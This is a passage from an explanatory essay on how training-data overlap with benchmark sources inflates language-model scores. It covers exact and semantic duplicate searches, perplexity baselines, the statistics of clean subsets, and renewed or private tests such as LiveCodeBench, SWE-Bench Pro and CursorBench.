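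The low figures are harder to explain. In the Pile, 956 of the 1,000 SQuAD entries were "clean", even though the Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia and so should contain most of SQuAD's source text. Light editing since 2016 would not hide the overlap. A 120-word passage has about 112 of the 50-character strings, and changing one word alters about nine of them. It would therefore take roughly ten scattered changes to make the passage clean.

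QNLI, a dataset built from SQuAD, suggests a possible reason. Dodge and colleagues found 1.8% of QNLI's questions and 53.6% of its Wikipedia sentences in C4, and the Pile's 2.8% is much closer to the figure for questions. Xu and colleagues may have searched for SQuAD's questions despite their rule for reading tests, or differences in formatting may have hidden the passages. They show the web pages behind seven matches, but none of the seven is from SQuAD. Until somebody checks, neither 2.8% nor 40.1% is a safe estimate of r.

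A figure of zero can also be misleading. HellaSwag had no dirty entries in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 sampled entries were suspicious. *Gaperon* also found exact matches for 19% of the WikiHow items in OLMo-2's training data, which includes DCLM. SWE-bench's figure is close to zero in every corpus too, but the search was for the issue, not the patch, and several models can recite some of the gold patches.

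To check whether the matching documents also contained the answers, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each dirty entry and about 850 characters of the matching document. For DCLM-baseline, it classified 82.6% of the dirty entries as having both the question and the correct answer in the document, in the benchmark's own form. It classified 10.9% as missing the answer and 1% as false matches, such as the everyday question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. The percentage of dirty entries therefore doesn't distinguish layers on its own, but reading the matches can.

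### Finding duplicates in different words

A search for exact strings will miss a semantic duplicate. To find these in the training data of Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

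cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The search had four steps:

1. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training.
2. For each test item and each of five datasets, they took 100 of the most similar training examples.
3. They asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each example posed the same task as the test item, or a broader one whose solution would also solve it.
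4. They had a stronger Gemini model check the pairs that the first had flagged.

The judging is necessary because similarity does not reliably identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were.

Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on the depth of the search, and was 28.4% when the researchers looked only at the closest match for each problem.

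Many of these duplicates look nothing like the test item. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems had different descriptions but the same algorithm. Only 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 2.2% of the sampled MBPP pairs matched nearly word for word. For example, one MBPP exercise is to check whether two lists have an element in common, and its duplicate is to list all the common elements. A duplicate can also contain a wrong answer. Another MBPP exercise is to find the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a function in a C-like language that gives the wrong volume because the language rounds 4/3 down to 1.

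#### How often the judge was wrong

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the judge. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. Where the training task was broader than the test task, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly classified at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

Because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted, and most of the pretraining data went unsearched, Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds. That is reasonable for the number of duplicates, but less clearly so for the share of items with at least one. If the judge wrongly accepts a fraction e of non-duplicates, and its errors are independent, the chance that an item with no duplicates gets at least one false match among 100 candidates is

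1 − (1 − e)¹⁰⁰

The chance of at least one false match is 63% for an error rate of 1%, and over 99% for 5.5%. The second model presumably removed many of the false matches. They are not a serious worry for MBPP anyway, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were judged to be duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate could produce. The CodeForces figure is less certain, since the average problem had only a few duplicates. However, the judge did not mark as duplicates any of the 46 CodeForces pairs that the researchers had labelled as unrelated or merely related.

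#### What the usual filters remove

The researchers then ran several decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had found. The table gives the share that each removed.

| Method | CodeForces, % | MBPP, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
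| Near-duplicate search with 13-word runs | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Two methods designed for code | – | 0.21 and 0.20 |
| All methods together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, which probably removed some of the duplicates that a word-matching filter would catch. The percentages may therefore understate what the filters remove from raw data. They still show that a corpus can pass all the usual checks and contain a solution to every MBPP exercise.

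Spiesberger and colleagues suggest filtering with a small model trained to recognise duplicates, and they trained two. On a trial set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the MBPP version found 125 of 140 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 others. In an ordinary corpus, though, only about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of a given MBPP item. At those error rates, the model would flag

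- 4 × 125/140 ≈ 3.6 real duplicates
- 9,996 × 3/420 ≈ 71 other examples

About 95% of what the filter removed would be harmless. It would work much better after an embedding search, because duplicates make up a large share of the closest matches. But a developer would first have to embed the whole corpus, and embedding just the 1% sample and the later training data took two days on eight high-end processors.

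### When the corpus is secret

All these methods need the training data. In 2023, Li proposed one that does not, because a text is usually more predictable to a model that has trained on it. Li measured predictability with the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

A perplexity value means little without something to compare it with, so Li used two baselines. One was Wikipedia text from the period covered by the models' training data, so the models had probably been trained on it. The other was articles created in June and July 2023, after the models came out. A model was probably trained on a test's passages if they are about as predictable to it as the first baseline, and probably wasn't if they are closer to the second.

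Li tried this on GPT-3 and three of Meta's first Llama models, using passages from SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and BoolQ. Li cut the baseline articles to the same average length of 107 words. The test passages were more predictable than the new articles for GPT-3 and the two larger Llama models, and the effect was weaker for the smallest Llama. Li took this as evidence of "significant memorisation".

The comparison covers only source text. Li left out the questions and answers because there were no new ones to serve as a baseline, so the result does not show whether the test items themselves are contaminated. It also applies to the test as a whole and cannot be used to flag particular items.

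New Wikipedia articles are also an imperfect baseline. They tend to cover recent events and obscure subjects, while SQuAD's passages come from some of the most linked-to articles in Wikipedia. A passage about steam engines might be more predictable to a model because its training data included many other texts on the subject. Li's result for XSum, the news summary test, suggests that differences of this kind matter. XSum was more predictable to the largest Llama model than the BBC articles from its training period. A test can't be more than fully memorised, so the XSum items must either have differed from the baseline in some other way or have appeared more often in the training data.

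The study is still useful as early evidence that models had already learned the passages in these reading tests, as one would expect of models trained on Wikipedia. Converting the difference in perplexity into test points would require knowing how much a familiar passage helps, which again means estimating Δ.

### Why a clean subset can mislead

The usual way to estimate Δ is to compare a model's scores on flagged and clean items. Suppose that a search flags 900 of a test's 1,000 items, and that the model answers about 70% correctly. The standard error of its score on the 100 clean items is

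√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The standard error on the 900 flagged items is 1.5 points, which makes the standard error of the difference about 4.8. If the true effect of overlap is 3 points, the measured gap could easily be anywhere from 12 points in favour of the flagged items to 6 points against them. Reducing the standard error on the clean items to 1 point would require 2,100 of them. GPT-3's results on clean subsets were imprecise for the same reason, and some of those subsets had only a few dozen items.

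More items would not solve the second problem, which is that flagged and clean items may differ in difficulty. If flagged items are D points easier for a model that has read none of the sources, the measured gap is

Δ + D

and nothing in the two scores separates the terms. There is good reason to expect D to differ from zero. Text that appears all over the web tends to be about well-known subjects. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

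Missed overlap causes a third problem, and this one always shrinks the estimate. Suppose that 90% of items really have their source text in the corpus, but the search finds only 40%. Of the 60% that look clean, five-sixths overlap too. The comparison is then between items that all overlap and items that mostly do, and the expected gap is

Δ × (1 − 5/6) = Δ/6

so an effect of 3 points would look like half a point. A developer could report in good faith that overlap had made no difference.

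### The same questions, models trained on other data

One way to check whether flagged and clean items differ in difficulty is to test models with different training data on both. *Gaperon* did this with MMLU after finding 24% of its questions in OLMo-2's training data, partly because that data included a quiz site with many of the electrical engineering questions and their answers and explanations. The table shows how many points higher each model scored on the flagged questions than on the rest.

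| Model | Lead on questions found in OLMo-2's data |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 5.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.9 |
| Lucie-7B | 3.8 |
| Gaperon-Pepper-8B | 6.5 |
| Gaperon-Garlic-8B | 8.5 |

OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the overlapping MMLU questions, which make up 24% of the test, than on the rest. Mistral-7B, whose developers used a different corpus, scored 5.4 points higher on the same questions, and the six models from outside the OLMo and Gaperon families scored 5.5 points higher on average. Subtracting that average leaves 0.7 points specific to OLMo-2, so the effect on its whole score is 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.2 points. Without this comparison, the estimate would be 0.24 × 6.2 ≈ 1.5 points.

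The smaller estimate may be too low, because the other models may have trained on the same quiz pages. Subtracting their lead would then remove some of the effect of overlap along with the difference in difficulty. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates, or higher if the search missed many leaked questions. The team also found false matches, especially in the social sciences, where several models did worse on the flagged questions.

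The gap between Garlic's scores on flagged and unflagged questions was 2 points larger than Pepper's, even though Garlic had trained on the whole test. The team suggests that Garlic memorised the flagged questions more easily because they were already in its earlier training data. An outsider who used OLMo-2's matches to correct Garlic's score would subtract about 2 points (0.24 × 8.5), but Garlic scored 19 points higher than Pepper on MMLU.

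### Open and closed corpora

With an open corpus, researchers can correct for leaked items if there are few of them. If 2% of a test's items appear in the corpus with their answers, memorising them can have added at most 2 points to the score, and removing them leaves nearly all of the test. Training on the leaked items may also improve a model's answers to other items, which this limit doesn't include. The limit isn't useful for source overlap when r is close to 1.

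With an open corpus, researchers can test the effect of source overlap directly. They can train one copy of a model with the source pages and one without, as Jiang and colleagues did on a small scale, and test both on the same items. The difference in scores estimates r × Δ without a clean subset or any assumption about difficulty. Continuing from a saved checkpoint, as Kocyigit and colleagues did in their translation experiment, takes less compute, but the checkpoint must not already have been trained on those pages. Few teams could afford to repeat the experiment for every test and every large model.

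When the corpus is closed, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. A list of flagged items would be more useful than a percentage, because others could compare several models on those items, as the Gaperon team did. Public crawls are a poor substitute for the developer's corpus. SQuAD's overlap figure changed from 33.0% to 10.1% between two snapshots taken weeks apart, and a developer may have used either, both or neither.

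A rough range may be the best that outsiders can do. In the studies of models that receive the passage with the question, familiar text raised scores by 0 to 3 points. If that also holds for a newer model that scores 90 on such a test, it would score between 87 and 90 on equally hard unfamiliar passages, whatever r is. This range is narrower than a clean subset of 100 items can give, but it relies on experiments with mostly small or old models. For HellaSwag, the estimates run from 0.4 points for exact matches in OLMo-2's data to about 14 for Llama 3, which is too wide to support any correction.

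## Do newer, private or rewritten tests escape the overlap?

If nobody can measure overlap well enough to correct a score, benchmark makers can instead try to avoid it. They have tried writing newer questions, using newer sources, rewording questions and keeping tests private. Most of these methods keep the test item out of the training data, but fewer address whether the source text is there too.

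### The date of the source

A test item has two writing dates, one for its source text and one for its question. The table shows what a model's pretraining corpus could contain if its training data ends in December 2025.

| Source text | Question | Source in the corpus? | Item in the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article from 2016 | Written in 2016 | Possible | Possible |
| The same article | Written in March 2026 | Possible | No |
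| News report from February 2026 | Written in March 2026 | Only if it reuses older text | No |

The item in the second row looks new, but the article behind it may appear many times in the model's training data. PIQA, for example, came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training corpus, but it drew on web pages that were already in that corpus. To rule out source overlap, the source has to be newer than the training data.

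Even a new source can contain old text. *BenchChecker* looked for this in RepoBench, a code-completion test, using 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023. It took snippets that recur within a repository but are rare elsewhere, gave models the beginning of each, and counted how often they produced the exact next word. The paper reports strong signs of memorisation for 68 to 82 of the repositories, depending on the model, when chance should account for no more than 29. Nearly all of these repositories were newer than the models' reported training data. One of them, a collection of Java course material, closely resembles a project of the same name uploaded to GitHub in 2018.

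Models completed up to 60% more lines exactly in repositories with these signs than in those without them. Some of that difference may arise because frequently copied code may also be easy to predict.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also warns that a recently published test set can still overlap with pretraining data. The paper scores models on how well they compress newly published text. A model needs fewer bits to store a passage it predicts well, so any passage reused from its training data directly improves its score.

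### Tests renewed from recent material

*LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) applies the source-date rule to reading comprehension. Its program gathers texts from a recent time window, finds the key information in each, removes it from the passage and asks about it. The paper found negligible memorisation, unlike on older tests. New sources are especially important in this format because a model that had read the full text could fill the gap from memory, whereas having read a SQuAD passage before helps little, since the passage already contains the answer.

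*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 coding problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces. Each problem has a release date, so researchers can test a model only on problems released after its training cutoff, or compare its scores on problems from before and after the cutoff.

Some models did worse on newer problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released the model. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

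A drop could also mean that the contests had become harder. One way to check is to compare the change in the suspect model's score with the change in the score of a model that had seen neither set:

(suspect model, old − new) − (other model, old − new)

If the new problems are harder, both models do worse, so comparing the models cancels out the difference in difficulty. Jain and colleagues found no drastic changes in scores over the same months for GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large or the Claude 3 models. The DeepSeek models' scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly stable. Contamination with LeetCode problems explains this pattern much better than a general rise in difficulty does.

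Chance doesn't plausibly explain DeepSeek's large drop either. LeetCode supplied 235 problems over about 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a monthly score of 60% has a standard error of about 12 points. Codestral's 8-point drop is less conclusive, because a modest change in the mix of problems could cause it.

These comparisons mostly detect item contamination. A contest problem is published as a complete task, and solutions soon follow, so there is no separate source text to study. A newly released problem may also need the same algorithm as one from 2015. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for about three-quarters of the CodeForces problems they examined.

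Renewed tests also become outdated, since a problem from March 2026 is new to a model whose training data ends in 2025 but may not be new to its successor. A fair comparison of several models can use only problems newer than all of their training data. Jain and colleagues therefore based their main results on the 349 problems released since September 2023 and set aside the other 162.

#### New issues from old projects

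Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the collection of tasks like those in SWE-bench. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. They used a language model to find the installation steps for each project, and a program to check that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the benchmark. They run every model with the same simple agent and prompts. After comparing results with SWE-bench Verified, they conclude that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on Verified.

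The two tests also differ in quality control. Engineers reviewed the tasks in Verified, while a fine-tuned model labels those in SWE-rebench. On 413 trial examples, the labeling model correctly judged whether a task's tests were sound 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. A model being tested might therefore score lower on SWE-rebench than on Verified because more of the SWE-rebench tasks are faulty.

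Tests built from new issues also still use much of the project's old code. A corpus that ends in 2025 cannot contain a bug fix from 2026, but it can contain years of that earlier code. Using new issues therefore keeps the gold patch out of the training data without removing the model's familiarity with the project, which probably accounted for much of the models' success at naming the right file in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

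### Rewritten questions

Rewriting questions takes less work than finding new material, but it leaves the source text unchanged. Rewording a SQuAD question as "By what other name do engineers know the Rankine cycle?" would defeat a model that had memorised the original wording, but the paragraph about steam engines and the answer stay the same.

When Chen and colleagues disguised SWE-bench tasks, changing the source code caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issues caused almost none. Rewording is still a reasonable defence against copied test items, though a model trained on semantic duplicates has in effect already trained on reworded versions.

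### Private tasks and private sources

Benchmark makers can also pay people to write new tasks in private. For OpenAI's GDPval, experts in each field write the tasks, and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". If the tasks stay secret, outsiders cannot inspect them for faults or search a corpus for them.

Secrecy also has to cover the source as well as the question, which is not the case for SQuAD's hidden test set.

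#### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, includes tests from both kinds of source. It divides 1,865 programming tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Is the code public? | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | No, it belongs to start-ups | No |

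The public code in SWE-Bench Pro has copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software derived from the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a web crawler can still download it. In February 2026, OpenAI tested models for memorisation of SWE-Bench Pro and found some, although it was rarer and less detailed than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

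Deng and colleagues also rewrote the issues, adding lists of requirements and any function names that the tests expect. This makes the tasks fairer but does not change the repositories. The reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, so recalling one in full would be much harder than recalling a two-line fix.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page compares two models on the public and commercial parts. The standard errors here treat the tasks as independent.

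| Model | Public, % | Commercial, % | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 8.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5's gap is about three times its standard error, while Claude's could be due to chance. Both standard errors are probably too small, because tasks from the same repository tend to be similarly hard. On some public repositories no model solved more than 10% of the tasks, and on others some models solved over half. With only 11 repositories in one part and 18 in the other, the choice of repositories could shift the averages by several points.

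The gap looks much larger in the paper by Deng and colleagues, where GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public part and 15.7% on the commercial part, but those two scores probably come from different settings. Scale Labs at first limited agents to 50 turns and capped the cost of each run, then raised the limit to 250 turns and dropped the cap. GPT-5's public score seems to have risen with the looser limits.

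#### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise came from changes in the agents. wombatech, a website that tracks the scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 running in Anthropic's own set-up, and gives 59.1% as the best result in Scale's standard set-up in June 2026. Because of such differences, the Center for AI Safety reran the test with the same set-up for every model, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

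Scores on the commercial part suggest that most of the improvement was not due to source overlap. The same website gives 47.1% as the best commercial score, from Claude Opus 4.6, up from an initial best of 17.8%. Models are unlikely to have gained those points by training on the start-ups' private code. Scale Labs lists Opus 4.6 at 51.9% on the public part, so its gap is 4.8 points, almost the same as the older Opus 4.1's. If models had improved mainly by learning the public repositories, the gap should have widened. This evidence is indirect and comes from a secondary source, and the settings changed in between.

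OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its advice to use the test.

Some broken tasks are too easy, because their tests let incomplete fixes through. Others have overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, so a correct solution may fail. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed a number of broken ones:

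- By the agents' count, there are 531 sound tasks, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults.
- By the engineers' count, there are 482 sound tasks, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69, which leaves at least 36.

A model might pass such a task because it follows the project's conventions, gets lucky, or remembers the fix from the public repository. OpenAI's audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

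Nor does the gap between the public and commercial parts. For a single model in a single set-up, the expected gap is

r × Δ + D + B

where r × Δ is the effect of overlap, D is the effect of any difference in difficulty, and B is the effect of any difference in the number and kind of broken tasks. D is unknown, and so is B, because the audit covered only the public part. A model that had never read the public repositories would provide an estimate of D + B, but nobody has reported results for one.

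### How a private codebase entered training data

CursorBench was meant to avoid these problems. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, builds the test from its own engineers' work. The engineers record their requests to a coding agent and the code changes they eventually submitted, according to a comment by Cursor researcher Sasha Rush quoted in *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). Cursor replaces the tasks every few months. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on one of Cursor's own models, describes the test as "completely avoiding train-set contamination".

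Later in 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released their jointly trained model, Grok 4.5. Cursor confirms in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase. The company says this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench but that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

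This was source overlap, and the model may also have trained on solutions to some tasks. The snapshot contained the solution to any task fixed before it was taken, unless someone had changed that part of the code again before the snapshot. For tasks fixed later, it contained only background. Cursor has not published the snapshot's date or how many tasks were fixed before and after it.

Cursor is well placed to measure the effect. It could compare Grok 4.5 with other models on tasks from before and after the snapshot, using the same subtraction as for LiveCodeBench. This would isolate the advantage from having read the fixes, but not the advantage from knowing the codebase in general, because that would help on both groups of tasks. Estimating the second advantage would require a version of the model trained without the snapshot.

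Cursor has since introduced new tasks. Its published results for version 4.1 include Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5. The episode suggests that a private source is safest when its owner is not also training the model. A company that builds both the test and the model has to keep the test tasks out of its training data, and outsiders can't check whether it has.

### What the saturation study measured

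A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They had expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, but found no meaningful difference. They advise benchmark makers not to rely on hidden test sets alone.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private. If half of all private benchmarks were saturated, the share in a random sample of four would have a standard error of 25 percentage points, so even a large benefit from keeping them private could go unnoticed.

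The study also did not measure overlap. For each benchmark, Akhtar and colleagues took the highest score s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅, and calculated

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference, calculated as if a test of n items had only √n items. S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. If the first and fifth models score 80% and 78% on a test of 1,000 items, S is 0.96. If both had gained 10 points from training on the sources, they would score 90% and 88%, and S would hardly change, falling to 0.94.

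Private tests may become saturated as readily as public ones and still give more accurate scores. Models' scores on a private test can converge because the models have all become good at the task. The two strongest predictors of saturation in the study were a benchmark's age and its number of items, with smaller tests more saturated. A larger test can separate models more finely, but if its sources are public, adding items does not reduce its overlap with pretraining data.

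### Keeping chosen sources out of training

The most direct remedy is to choose the test's sources before training and exclude them from the corpus, which requires the developer's cooperation. Deleting one website is not enough. OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training data, but passages copied onto other sites probably remained. A thorough exclusion would also have to find quotations, translations and close paraphrases, which the usual filters miss.

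Removing articles before training need not deprive the model of much knowledge. A developer could pick 2,000 Wikipedia articles and remove a random half of them, along with their copies, from the training data. Writers who did not know which articles were removed would then write questions about all 2,000. Because the split is random, the two sets of questions should be about equally hard, and the difference between the model's scores on them would estimate Δ.

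The test would need to be large. With 1,000 independent questions in each half and a score of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

That is too imprecise to detect a 3-point effect reliably. With 5,000 questions in each half, it falls to 0.8 points. The result would apply to one model and one kind of source, but getting it would not require a clean subset or a second model trained from scratch.

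### Control benchmarks

When nobody can control the training data, a second benchmark can at least show whether a model's success extends beyond one test. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough checks. The scores were moderately correlated (0.72). Some models did about equally well on both benchmarks, but others did well only on HumanEval+. For example, a small DeepSeek model fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench.

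The models with lopsided scores were mostly fine-tuned versions of open models, while the base models scored about as well on one test as on the other. A fine-tuned model has the same pretraining as its base model, so the imbalance probably arose in fine-tuning, perhaps from training on exercises that resemble HumanEval. Source text in the pretraining corpus is a less likely cause.

A control test can reveal source overlap only if the model is less familiar with its sources than with those of the original test. A model may score equally well on two tests made from Wikipedia because it has read the articles behind both. A better control for a Wikipedia-based reading test would use private documents of similar length and difficulty, with the same instructions to the question writers. People should also take both tests, as they did in Miller and colleagues' study. If the model's score falls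 much more than theirs, its success on Wikipedia does not fully carry over to the new documents. Unfamiliar style and subject matter could still explain the fall, even if having read the particular Wikipedia articles made no difference.
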